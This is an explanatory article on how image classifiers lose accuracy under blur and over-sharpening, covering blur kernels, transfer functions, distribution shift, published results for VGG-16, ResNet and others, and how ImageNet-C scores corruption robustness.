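# Out-of-distribution generalisation of image classifiers under changes in blur and sharpness

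## What blur, sharpness and distribution shift mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. It learns the labels from example pictures, most of which are sharp. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) point out in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* that the photographs in ImageNet, the standard training collection with 1,000 categories, come from a photo-sharing site, where people tend to upload their better shots. The pictures a classifier receives in everyday use are less carefully selected. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability to classify correctly when the pictures in use differ from those in training, and blur is a common difference.

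Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, gave a photograph of a Persian cat to VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and the network labelled it correctly. When they blurred the photograph a little, roughly as a badly focused camera would, the label changed to "toy poodle". Vasiljevic and colleagues tried a closer imitation of defocus on the same network, and in their example the true class dropped from first to sixth in the network's ranking. VGG-16 is now a historical model, but Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, tested more than 70 vision models on images with realistic lens blur and still found a lack of robustness.

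### Blur as convolution

A lens in perfect focus sends the light from one point of the scene to one point on the sensor. Blur spreads that light out, and the pattern into which a single point spreads is the blur kernel (in optics, the point spread function). To get the blurred photograph, replace every point of the sharp image with a copy of the kernel, scaled to the brightness of that point, and add up the copies. This operation is convolution. For pixels it reads

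y(i) = Σ k(u) · x(i − u), summed over all offsets u,

where x is the sharp image, y the blurred one and k the kernel. The weights in k sum to one, so overall brightness stays the same and each new pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours. Take a kernel that averages three pixels in a row. It turns the edge 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 into the ramp 0, 0, 3, 6, 9, 9. It turns the stripes 9, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 into a flat 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, and the stripes are gone.

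Different physical causes give kernels of different shapes.

Defocus blur occurs when an object lies off the plane of focus, so that light rays from each point on it spread over a small disk on the sensor instead of converging. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Cho, 2026) calls this disk by its optical name, the circle of confusion. The disk takes its shape from the lens opening, and it grows as the object moves away from the plane of focus or as the aperture widens.

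A motion blur kernel has the shape of the movement that caused the blur. A subject that crosses the frame at constant speed while the shutter is open leaves a straight streak, so its kernel is a straight line one pixel wide. An unsteady hand moves the whole camera along an irregular path, and the kernel has the shape of that path. Vasiljevic and colleagues simulated camera shake with random curves through six control points and varied the brightness along each curve.

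Gaussian blur has a bell-shaped kernel whose width is given by its standard deviation σ, in pixels. No single physical cause produces it. Bergstrom, Conran and Messinger (2023), in *Gaussian Blur and Relative Edge Response*, attribute its popularity to its simple mathematics, its presence in every image library and its rough resemblance to real lens blur. Two Gaussian blurs in succession are equivalent to one with σ equal to √(σ₁² + σ₂²). If a lens blurs an image with a σ of 1 pixel and a researcher adds blur with a σ of 2 pixels in software, the total σ is about 2.24 pixels.

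All of these are idealisations. Bergstrom and colleagues simulated optical kernels, fitted the closest Gaussian to each, and found that the two produced edges of different steepness. Müller and colleagues criticise disk kernels on similar grounds. Real lenses also have aberrations such as astigmatism and coma, which smear light in a preferred direction and leave coloured fringes, and Müller and colleagues conclude that accuracy under disk blur only weakly predicts accuracy under these aberrations. The kernel of a real lens also changes from the centre of the image to the corner and with the distance of the object, so a single convolution describes only a small region well.

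Most software makes a subtler error by averaging stored pixel values, which represent brightness on a non-linear scale. Optical blur mixes light before the camera processes it. An equal mix of black and white light is stored as about 188 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, but averaging the stored values gives about 128. Lee and colleagues therefore blur in linear light and simulate the camera's processing afterwards.

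Kernel sizes also mean little without the image size. The defocus disk in the VGG-16 example had a radius of 8 pixels in an image whose shorter side was 384 pixels. Shrinking the image so that this side is 256 pixels would reduce the radius to about 5.3 pixels.

### What blur does to fine detail

Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Convolution leaves the spatial frequency of each wave alone and multiplies its contrast by a factor H(f), the transfer function. Frequency f counts cycles per pixel. Its maximum on a pixel grid is 0.5, where light and dark alternate from one pixel to the next. For Gaussian blur

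H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²).

*Operator-Based Information Theory for Imaging* (2026) gives the same formula in terms of angular frequency, k = 2πf. A pattern that repeats every ten pixels (f = 0.1) keeps exp(−0.197) = 82% of its contrast after blur with σ = 1. With σ = 4, the exponent is sixteen times larger and the pattern keeps 4%. Because the exponent depends on the squares of σ and f, fine detail disappears abruptly while broad shapes hardly change.

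| Pattern repeats every | f (cycles per pixel) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 10 pixels | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 4 pixels | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| 2 pixels | 0.5 | 0.007 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The σ = 2 column corresponds to the blur that changed the classifier's prediction from Persian cat to toy poodle. This blur removes detail as fine as fur but leaves the animal's outline nearly intact.

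Lens makers summarise the same curve with one number, the frequency at which contrast falls to half. Müller and colleagues give about 0.25 cycles per pixel as an example for a good lens and 0.0625 for a poor one. A Gaussian blur reaches half contrast at f = 0.187/σ, so these lenses correspond roughly to σ = 0.75 and σ = 3. A Gaussian with σ = 4 therefore blurs an image more than the poor lens does.

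Each of the other kernels has its own transfer function. A horizontal streak leaves horizontal stripes unchanged and weakens only detail that varies horizontally. It removes some frequencies completely, as the three-pixel average removed the three-pixel stripes. Some finer patterns remain, but they are faint and inverted, with light bands where the dark ones were. A disk also removes some frequencies and inverts some finer patterns, but it does so in every direction.

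For Gaussian blur, H(f) is never exactly zero, so in principle dividing by it recovers the sharp image. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) similarly proves that correcting the statistics of the test images removes Gaussian blur perfectly, given infinitely many samples. In practice, images contain noise and have only 256 brightness levels. If a pattern repeats every four pixels and varies by 100 levels, blur with σ = 4 reduces that variation to less than a millionth of a level, and rounding erases it. *Operator-Based Information Theory for Imaging* accounts for this with a threshold below which a frequency counts as unrecoverable, and more frequencies fall below it as σ grows.

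### Sharpening

Sharpening amplifies the high frequencies. The usual recipe blurs a copy of the image, subtracts the copy from the original to isolate the fine detail, and adds that detail back with a strength a:

sharpened x = x + a(x − blurred x).

Each frequency is then multiplied by 1 + a(1 − H), where H is the factor by which the blur used for the copy scales that frequency. H is near 1 for broad shapes, so they hardly change, and near 0 for the finest detail, which is multiplied by nearly 1 + a.

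This kind of sharpening only partly undoes blur, and no single strength a is right for all frequencies. Suppose a lens has blurred a picture with σ = 1 and someone sharpens it with a = 1, using a copy blurred again with σ = 1. At f = 0.25, the lens left 0.29 of the original contrast. Sharpening multiplies that by 1 + (1 − 0.29) = 1.71, which gives 0.29 × 1.71 = 0.50, so half the contrast is still missing. Raising a to 3.43 would fully restore the contrast at this frequency, but would also raise the contrast at f = 0.1 to 1.33 times its true value.

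At edges, the excess appears as halos. The ramp 0, 0, 3, 6, 9, 9 from above, sharpened with the three-pixel average and a = 1, becomes 0, −1, 3, 6, 10, 9. The middle of the ramp is no steeper, but there is now a dark dip on one side and a bright peak on the other, which the eye sees as a crisper edge. Sharpening an already sharp picture exaggerates detail and noise beyond anything in the scene. If a classifier was trained on ordinary photographs, an over-sharpened picture differs from its training data in the opposite direction from a blurred one.

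(In the study of neural network training, "sharpness" also means how steeply the training loss rises around a minimum, which has nothing to do with the sharpness of images.)

### Distribution shift and its variants

A distribution shift is any change between training and use in P(x, y), the probability that a classifier is given image x with correct label y. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images P(x) changes but P(y | x), the probability of label y given image x, does not. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) treats blur, noise and similar damage to test images as covariate shift. This description suits blur because defocusing a photograph of a cat does not change its correct label.

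OOD generalisation means classifying correctly after such a shift, with the same list of classes as before. A classifier that generalises still labels a blurred photograph of a telephone "telephone". OOD detection, despite its similar name, means flagging an unfamiliar input and declining to label it, for example by answering "unknown" when the object is not in the list. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, calls detection "unknown class rejection" to distinguish it from generalisation. The two aims can conflict, because a detector that readily rejects unfamiliar inputs may also reject blurred telephones.

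Flagging blurred images can be useful. Vasiljevic and colleagues found that the entropy of VGG-16's predictions, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes, rose from 1.18 on sharp images to 3.80 under the radius-8 defocus. An application could ask for another photograph when entropy is high, but this would not identify what was in the first one.

Spratling also doubts that "distribution" is a helpful word. Strictly, every image outside the training set is new to the classifier, and the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution is arbitrary. Distance from the training images is also a poor guide to difficulty. Two views of one object can differ in almost every pixel and both be easy to classify, while a change too small to notice can cause an error. The objection matters less for blur, because one can state the kernel and its size without defining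 the boundary exactly.

### The best attainable accuracy

The covariate-shift assumption, that P(y | x) stays the same as in training, holds for mild blur but fails for strong blur. For example, a dataset might contain two classes of tile in equal numbers, one plain grey and the other grey with fine stripes that repeat every four pixels. In sharp images, a plain grey picture always shows a plain tile. After Gaussian blur with σ = 4, the stripes vanish, so every picture is plain grey and half of them show striped tiles. The probability that a plain grey picture shows a plain tile has fallen from 1 to 0.5, and no classifier can score above 50%.

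The right benchmark for accuracy on blurred images is the best accuracy any classifier could attain on them, not clean accuracy, which is measured on the original undegraded images. This best attainable accuracy is the average, over blurred images z, of the largest P(y | z) across classes y. An ideal classifier would reach it by always picking the most likely class given the information left after blurring.

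Nobody can compute this for real photographs, but training a network on exactly the blur in question gives a lower bound. Vasiljevic and colleagues did so for the radius-8 defocus, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. VGG-16 scored 90.88% on sharp images and 60.97% on defocused ones. After further training on defocused images alone, it scored 88.43% on them. The mismatch between training and use therefore caused more than 27 of the 30 points lost, and a lack of information in the images caused at most two and a half (fewer if a better network could score higher). This is strong evidence that ordinary defocus, even when it looks severe, leaves most ImageNet categories distinguishable, and that the network's reliance on fine detail was the larger problem.

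The highest accuracy a classifier can reach on blurred images depends on the classes. Telling a telephone from a cat takes little detail. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) reports something like a threshold for single cells in microscope image patches 40 pixels across, with moderate blur leaving the distinguishing cues largely intact and accuracy falling once the blur is severe enough to remove fine spatial detail. Past that point, some of the loss may be impossible for any method to recover.

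### Three goals under one name

Papers on "robustness to blur" pursue at least three different things, and a good result on one says little about the others.

Accuracy on known blur is a classifier's accuracy on images whose type and strength of blur were included in its training. This matters for a fixed installation, such as a camera over a conveyor belt, because an engineer can measure the blur kernel once and train the classifier for it.

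Accuracy on unseen blur means accuracy on types or strengths of blur that were left out of training. Most applications need this because their designers do not control the optics. An app that accepts photographs from the public will receive every kind of defocus and camera shake. Even a manufacturer who chooses the lens cannot fix the blur kernel permanently. Müller and colleagues note that car cameras vary within production tolerances, and that heat and ageing add to their aberrations over the years. Accuracy can be much lower on unseen blur than on known blur. The network that Vasiljevic and colleagues trained only on radius-8 defocus scored 88.43% on that blur, but 28.02% on horizontal motion blur 8 pixels long, where the original VGG-16 scored 83.32%. On sharp images it scored 16.10%. The training recipe was deliberately extreme, but reporting only the 88.43% could have made the network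 look robust.

Accuracy under any label-preserving shift is the broadest of the three. It covers fog, noise, compression and any other change to the picture that doesn't change what it shows. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, treats generalisation to unforeseen corruptions as a separate problem. Such generalisation is useful in practice because nobody can list in advance everything that will happen to a camera outdoors. It also tests what the classifier has learned. Modas argues that if a classifier has learned the concept behind a class, its answers should stay the same under changes that leave the concept alone. Training on known distortions does not guarantee this. In his example, a classifier trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees may well fail on larger ones.

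None of these goals involves an opponent. An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image x, chosen to make the classifier err. In the usual formulation, which Modas also gives, δ maximises the classifier's loss on x + δ while its size stays within a perturbation radius ε. This means δ is chosen to exploit the weaknesses of one classifier on one image, whereas a lens blurs every image in the same way, regardless of the classifier.

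## How much accuracy classifiers lose on blurred or over-sharpened images

Researchers can measure how much accuracy a classifier loses to blur by blurring a whole test set and counting the additional errors. Dodge and Karam did this in 2016 for four networks trained on ImageNet, the largest of which was VGG-16, with 138 million parameters. They took ten images from each of the 1,000 categories and degraded them with noise, reduced contrast, two kinds of compression, and Gaussian blur with σ from 1 to 9 pixels. All four networks lost a great deal of accuracy at moderate blur, whereas JPEG compression had little effect until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100. VGG-16 held up best under every kind of degradation.

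Dodge and Karam give σ in pixels but not the image size needed to interpret it. Later that year, Vasiljevic and colleagues resized each ImageNet validation image to a shorter side of 384 pixels before convolving it with a blur kernel and rounding to the usual 256 brightness levels. They then resized the blurred image to a shorter side of 128, 256 or 512 pixels and passed it to a VGG-16 trained only on sharp images. VGG-16 takes 224 × 224 pixel inputs, so on larger images they ran it at many positions and averaged the outputs. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy, again counting its top five answers.

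| Blur (in pixels, at a shorter side of 384) | Scale 128 | Scale 256 | Scale 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.07% | 90.88% | 90.76% |
| Defocus, radius 2 | 74.83% | 88.06% | 85.43% |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 68.48% | 81.48% | 66.86% |
| Defocus, radius 6 | 61.03% | 72.69% | 40.64% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 53.34% | 60.97% | 22.52% |
| Horizontal motion, length 4 | 75.37% | 89.11% | 86.59% |
| Horizontal motion, length 8 | 70.73% | 83.32% | 71.50% |
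| Camera shake | 58.91% | 69.02% | 44.77% |
| Gaussian, σ = 4 | 56.34% | 62.38% | 19.76% |
| Gaussian, σ = 8 | 30.15% | 17.39% | 3.41% |

At scale 256, defocus of radius 4 doubled the error rate from 9% to 19%, and radius 8 doubled it again to 39%.

The spread of the blur kernel seems to matter more than its exact shape. Light spread evenly over a disk has a standard deviation of half the radius along each axis, so a radius-8 disk spreads light about as far as a Gaussian with σ = 4. VGG-16 scored 60.97% on images blurred with the disk and 62.38% on those blurred with the Gaussian. A streak 8 pixels long has a standard deviation of about 2.3 pixels along its length and none across it. It lowered accuracy slightly less than the radius-4 disk, whose standard deviation is 2 pixels in both directions.

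The loss was only slightly smaller when Vasiljevic and colleagues repeated the defocus tests on a ResNet, a newer, deeper network with shortcut connections between its layers. Its accuracy fell from 92.89% on sharp images to 66.14% at radius 8, a loss of 27 points compared with 30 for VGG-16. Both networks are now old, but the 2025 tests by Müller and colleagues show that the problem persists in newer ones.

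### Why enlarging a blurred image makes things worse

Each row of the table shows the same blurred pictures at three sizes. Enlarging a picture from scale 256 to scale 512 removes no information, and it barely changed accuracy on sharp images. On images with radius-8 defocus blur, it cut accuracy from 60.97% to 22.52%.

This happens because enlarging the picture also enlarges the blur. The radius-8 disk has a radius of 5.3 pixels at scale 256 and 10.7 at scale 512, so a blurred edge spans twice as many pixels. The filters in the network's first layers cover a fixed number of pixels, so the wider edge looks even less like the crisp edges in the training images.

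VGG-16's accuracy followed the blur measured in its own input pixels much more closely than the amount of detail left in the picture. This can be seen by comparing entries with the same blur in input pixels. Radius 4 at scale 512 and radius 8 at scale 256 both come to 5.3 pixels, and VGG-16 scored 66.86% on the first and 60.97% on the second. For Gaussian blur, it scored 19.76% with σ = 4 at scale 512 and 17.39% with σ = 8 at scale 256. For horizontal motion, it scored 86.59% with length 4 at scale 512 and 83.32% with length 8 at scale 256. In each pair, the first picture is blurred half as much relative to its objects and so keeps more detail, but accuracy on it was only 2 to 6 points higher.

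Shrinking the image should therefore help, and it did for the strongest blur (σ = 8), raising accuracy from 17.39% at scale 256 to 30.15% at scale 128. For weaker blur, the gain did not make up for the accuracy lost by making objects smaller than any in the training images. Even on sharp images, accuracy fell by 15 points at scale 128.

A common way to raise accuracy on clean images is to run the network at two scales and average the results. Combining scales 256 and 512 raised VGG-16's score on sharp images from 90.88% to 92.17%, but lowered its score on radius-8 defocus from 60.97% to 51.40%. Interpreting a claim that a classifier withstands "a blur of 4 pixels" requires knowing the image's size both when it was blurred and when it reached the network.

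### Confidence on blurred images

VGG-16's outputs also became less certain as blur increased, with mean entropy rising from 1.18 on sharp images to 2.61 at radius 4 and 3.80 at radius 8. If Vasiljevic and colleagues used natural logarithms, these values correspond to an even split between about 3, 14 and 45 classes. Dodge and Karam similarly found that, for individual images, the probability each network gave to the correct class fell as image quality worsened.

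Abstaining or asking for another photograph whenever entropy is high discards some useful answers. At radius 8 the true class was still among the top five for 61% of images, so an application that refused every blurred picture would lose many of these answers. A good entropy threshold has to separate right answers from wrong ones among equally blurred pictures, and average entropies are not enough to determine whether it can.

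Using a classifier's probabilities, for instance to act only on answers above 80%, requires the classifier to be calibrated. When a calibrated classifier gives answers a probability of 80%, 80% of them are correct. Its cross-entropy, which is the average over all images of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, also equals the mean entropy of its outputs, and this is easy to test. Overconfidence makes the cross-entropy larger than the mean entropy.

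Vasiljevic and colleagues report a cross-entropy of 1.21 on sharp images, 2.65 at radius 4 and 3.87 at radius 8, each between 1.4% and 1.9% above the corresponding entropy. Taken at face value, this suggests that VGG-16's confidence fell almost exactly in step with its accuracy. However, the paper does not define its cross-entropy, and the margin is surprisingly constant for a measure that depends on the correct answers. Averages can also agree when a network is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. The entropy figures support using low confidence as a warning sign of blur, but they are weak evidence that a stated 80% on a blurred picture means an 80% chance of being right.

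### Comparison with people

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) gave people and networks the same classification task. In the blur experiment, six observers viewed greyscale images 224 pixels square. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise to limit further processing in the brain. The observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or boat. The experiment used eight levels of Gaussian blur, from none to σ = 40 pixels, and each observer judged 160 images per level. For the three networks (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152), the experimenters added up the probabilities of the ImageNet classes in each everyday category and took the category with the highest total as the answer.

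People did better than all three networks under blur, and by a wider margin than under reduced contrast. They did so even though they saw each picture only briefly and the networks had already trained on the sharp originals, which came from ImageNet's training set. But people see blur every day, because anything outside the eye's plane of focus is blurred, so in the terms used earlier the blur was known to the observers and unseen by the networks. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks directly on a distortion, those networks outscored the observers on it, so the human advantage in 2018 probably came more from experience than from any limit on what such networks can learn.

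As the images got worse, people continued to use all 16 categories about equally often, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. The bias was most extreme under noise, where ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle". This can happen even when each prediction has high entropy, because a class that is only slightly more probable than the others on every image is still chosen every time. The bias matters when the outputs are counted, since a wildlife camera that drifts out of focus could then produce a false surge in one species instead of random errors spread across many.

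A later study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), supplied the benchmark now used for such comparisons, called model-vs-human. It has 17 sets of altered images and again uses 16 categories and 200-millisecond exposures. Besides accuracy it scores error consistency, which measures whether a model and a person get the same images wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

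A model and a person count as agreeing on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right on 80% of images. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If they actually agree on 80%, then κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that models now outperform people on some corruptions, though this does not establish which does better under blur. Their main test model was a version of CLIP, a web-scale model that matches images to text descriptions. It reached 78% accuracy across the benchmark, with an error consistency with people of 0.28. Blurring the model's test images with σ = 2.5 pixels raised error consistency to 0.37, and shrinking them to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarging them again raised it to 0.35. The people had seen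 the images without this extra blur.

Wolff and colleagues attribute the result to human eyesight. People see little fine detail in an image shown for 200 milliseconds, and a Gaussian filter of about this width approximates what they do see. If they are right, the observers in these experiments were effectively seeing somewhat blurred pictures, and the model made different mistakes partly because it had finer detail. Accuracy may also account for some of the gain, since blur changes the model's accuracy and κ can reach its maximum only when model and person are about equally accurate. A higher κ shows only that the model's errors fell on more of the same pictures as people's errors, not that the model got better at recognising blurred objects.

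### Medical images

Everyday categories such as dog and boat differ in outline, which survives a lot of blur, whereas skin diseases often differ in texture. Mishra, Imaizumi and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Deep learning Methods in Dermatological Workflow*, trained a ResNet-50 to tell ten skin conditions apart in photographs submitted by users. Its accuracy fell from 86.90% to 74.85% when they blurred the test photographs with a Gaussian kernel only 5 pixels wide. (They call this motion blur, but the kernel has no direction.) Other shifts can reduce accuracy much more. A ResNet-50 trained on their images scored 32% on photographs from a different collection, sorted into the same ten conditions.

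*Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (March 2026) measured how accurately classifiers identified cell types in 40-pixel patches from colorectal cancer specimens at several strengths of blur. The table covers a small ResNet and a small vision transformer (CustomViT), both trained from scratch, and UNI, a 303-million-parameter transformer pretrained largely on pathology images, whose last block the researchers retrained for this task. A vision transformer cuts an image into tiles and learns which tiles to relate to each other, while a convolutional network such as ResNet slides small filters over the image. Scores are macro-F1, which combines missed cells and false alarms for each class and averages over the classes; 1 is perfect. The first figure in each table entry is for blur applied before the image was reduced to 40 pixels, and the second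 is for blur applied afterwards.

| Gaussian σ (in pixels of the 40-pixel image) | ResNet | CustomViT | UNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 0.917 | 0.780 |
| 0.4 | 0.548 / 0.552 | 0.906 / 0.913 | 0.766 / 0.779 |
| 0.8 | 0.527 / 0.528 | 0.839 / 0.843 | 0.676 / 0.673 |
| 1.6 | 0.435 / 0.445 | 0.580 / 0.598 | 0.469 / 0.465 |

Scores changed little up to σ = 0.4 and then fell quickly, roughly as the transfer function for Gaussian blur predicts. At σ = 0.4 the finest detail on the pixel grid keeps 45% of its contrast. At σ = 0.8 it keeps 4%, and at σ = 1.6 even patterns that repeat every four pixels keep only 4%. A σ of 1.6 pixels is 4% of the width of the patch, equivalent to a σ of about 15 in a 384-pixel image, so the blur is stronger than a direct comparison with the σ values for ImageNet would suggest.

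Switching the order of blurring and resizing changed the results by at most 0.02. The researchers scaled σ in proportion to image size, so a 400-pixel patch received ten times the σ of its 40-pixel copy. Real defocus happens before any resizing, but most robustness tests blur the resized image because it is easier. On this evidence, blurring after resizing is harmless as long as σ is scaled in the same way.

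At σ = 1.6, with blur applied before resizing, the convolutional network, ResNet, lost 21% of its clean score, while the transformers CustomViT and UNI lost 37% and 40%. CustomViT stayed ahead throughout, but its lead over ResNet shrank from 0.36 to 0.15. The study concludes that the transformers were no more robust than ResNet and that their advantage lay in clean accuracy, but these relative losses suggest that they were less robust. The better classifiers may have owed their lead to fine detail that ResNet had never learned to use and that blur removed. A comparison of three networks with such different clean scores cannot show whether transformers in general are more or less sensitive to blur.

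### Images sharper than the training images

The same kind of experiment could measure how over-sharpening affects accuracy, by testing a classifier trained on ordinary photographs on increasingly sharpened images and counting the errors. None of the studies described so far did this, and their evidence on over-sharpening is limited and indirect.

A classifier can lose as much accuracy on images sharper than its training images as on blurrier ones. The clearest example is a VGG-16 that Vasiljevic and colleagues retrained only on images with radius-8 defocus blur. Its accuracy fell by 21 points, to 67.03%, when the blur was reduced to radius 4, and by 72 points on sharp images. The original network lost 30 points when tested on radius-8 defocus instead of sharp images.

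An ordinary sharpening filter should not be expected to cause losses that large. Going from radius-8 defocus to a sharp picture multiplies the contrast of nearly invisible detail many times over, while a sharpening filter with strength a = 1 at most doubles the contrast at any frequency. Even a mild Gaussian blur with σ = 1 divides the contrast of patterns that repeat every four pixels by more than three. Moderate sharpening is a smaller change by this measure, although it also amplifies noise and adds halos that ordinary photographs lack.

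Geirhos and colleagues tested the opposite extreme with a high-pass experiment, in which they subtracted a blurred copy from each image and kept only the difference, the fine detail that sharpening would add back. The three networks again did worse than people, by one of the wider margins in the study. Unlike sharpened photographs, however, these images had lost their broad shapes and much of their contrast.

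In practice, most sharpening happens during camera processing. In *ISP4ML*, Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues (2019) simulated the steps that turn raw sensor readings into a finished picture, including noise removal, brightness adjustment and colour correction. They did not include a sharpening step, but their noise removal step slightly softens the image, since removing noise tends to blur fine detail. When they trained and tested small networks with and without noise removal, average accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points, and some networks were less accurate with it.

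Hansen and colleagues mostly processed training and test images in the same way, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of a mismatch. In one exception, they trained a network on simulated images from one sensor and tested it on simulated images from another. With raw images and no added blur, accuracy fell from 53.9% to 31.7%, a loss of 22.2 points. Processing tuned to each sensor reduced the loss to 4.3 points. The sensors differed in colour response and noise, among other things, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sharpness.

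## How test sets for blur are built and scored

The experiments described so far used different kernels, image sizes and scores, so their results are hard to compare. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a shared test set, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which makes 3.75 million test images. Three corruptions are noise, four are blur, and the rest are weather effects such as fog and digital changes such as JPEG compression.

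### The four blurs in ImageNet-C

The four are defocus blur, motion blur, glass blur (a view through a frosted window) and zoom blur (a camera that rushes towards the object). The machine-learning package YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the code, with these settings for full-sized images. (Its developers rewrote the motion blur, so that effect may differ slightly from the original.)

| Blur | Setting | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
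|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | Radius of disk, pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Glass | Farthest pixel swap, pixels | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Motion | σ along the streak, pixels | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Zoom | Largest enlargement, approximate | 10% | 15% | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Gaussian (for tuning only) | σ, pixels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The code for defocus blur convolves the image with a disk whose edge is slightly softened. The code for motion blur convolves it with a straight streak at a random angle, brightest in the middle and fading towards the ends.

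The other two blurs have no single kernel. Zoom blur averages the image with a series of enlarged copies of itself, so the centre stays sharp and everything else smears outwards. At severity 5, a detail 50 pixels from the centre spreads over about 15 pixels. Glass blur applies a weak Gaussian blur, swaps pixels with randomly chosen neighbours, and then blurs again.

These severities are high. The strongest defocus that Vasiljevic and colleagues tested had a radius of 5.3 pixels at scale 256, which falls between severities 2 and 3, and it raised VGG-16's error from 9% to 39%. The severity-5 disk spreads light about as far as a Gaussian with σ = 5, whereas a poor lens corresponds to a σ of about 3. The code also averages stored pixel values instead of light intensities, and it applies the same kernel to red, green and blue.

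### The rule against training on the test corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. They allow training with ordinary cropping, mirroring and distortions other than the 15. If a network trained on the test blurs, its score would measure accuracy on known blur, but readers would mistake it for accuracy on unseen blur. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, including Gaussian blur.

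The rule is weak because it excludes only the exact corruptions and admits close relatives. VGG-16 scored almost the same under a Gaussian and a disk of equal spread, so a network tuned on Gaussian blur has an advantage on defocus. In a less obvious case, *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) trained networks on several kinds of altered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. None of the images were motion blurred, but networks trained on overlaid copies with geometric changes did much better under motion blur than a network trained on clean images. Colour changes did not help. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture is convolution with a kernel made of a few dots, so these networks had in effect trained on blur.

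CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels square, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, found that results at that size do not predict robustness on larger images. Training on images that look blurred should still raise blur scores at any size, so interpreting a good ImageNet-C blur score requires checking the training recipe for anything that resembles blur. LAION-C, a later test set, uses more artificial distortions because of the same concern about web photographs, many of which are already blurred.

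### The corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption c,

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), with both sums over severities s = 1 to 5,

where E(s, c) is the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong. A corruption error (CE) of 100% means as many errors as AlexNet. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 CEs.

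ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, has an mCE of 76.7%, with CEs of 75% for defocus blur, 89% for glass, 78% for motion and 80% for zoom. These scores make it look more robust than it is, because they are relative to AlexNet, a very weak baseline. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) reports that ResNet-50 misclassified 61%, 73%, 61% and 64% of the images under the same four blurs, compared with 23.9% of clean images. Dividing the error rates for blurred images by the CEs shows that AlexNet misclassified about 80% of them.

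A lower CE can also come entirely from better clean accuracy. Blur raises AlexNet's error by 37 points, from 43.5% on clean images to about 80%, and ResNet-50's by 41 points, from 23.9% to an average of 65%. ResNet-50 still makes fewer errors on blurred images because its clean error is lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure the increase in error with a relative CE, which subtracts the clean error from every term in both sums. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's relative CE is 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's.

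### How an average can hide a failure on blur

Only four of the 15 corruptions are blurs, so a network can do badly on all four and still have a good mCE. Suppose network A has a CE of 80% on every corruption, so its mCE is also 80%. Network B has a CE of 68% on the 11 other corruptions and 100% on the four blurs. Its mCE is (11 × 68 + 4 × 100) / 15 = 76.5%, so B ranks above A even though it handles blur no better than AlexNet.

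When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with speckle noise, a grain that is stronger in bright areas, its mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7% to 68.3%. Nearly three-quarters of this improvement came from the three noise corruptions, whose corruption errors (CEs) fell by 28 to 35 points. The CE for motion blur fell by one point, and the CE for zoom blur stayed at 80%.

Adding up error rates across severities also hides differences between networks. A network that misclassifies half the images at every severity has the same total as one that misclassifies 20% at each of the three mildest severities and 95% at each of the two strongest. The second is much better for a camera that is never more than slightly out of focus. The useful figures for blur are the error rates for each blur type and severity, alongside the error rate on clean images.

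### Corruptions that measure the same thing

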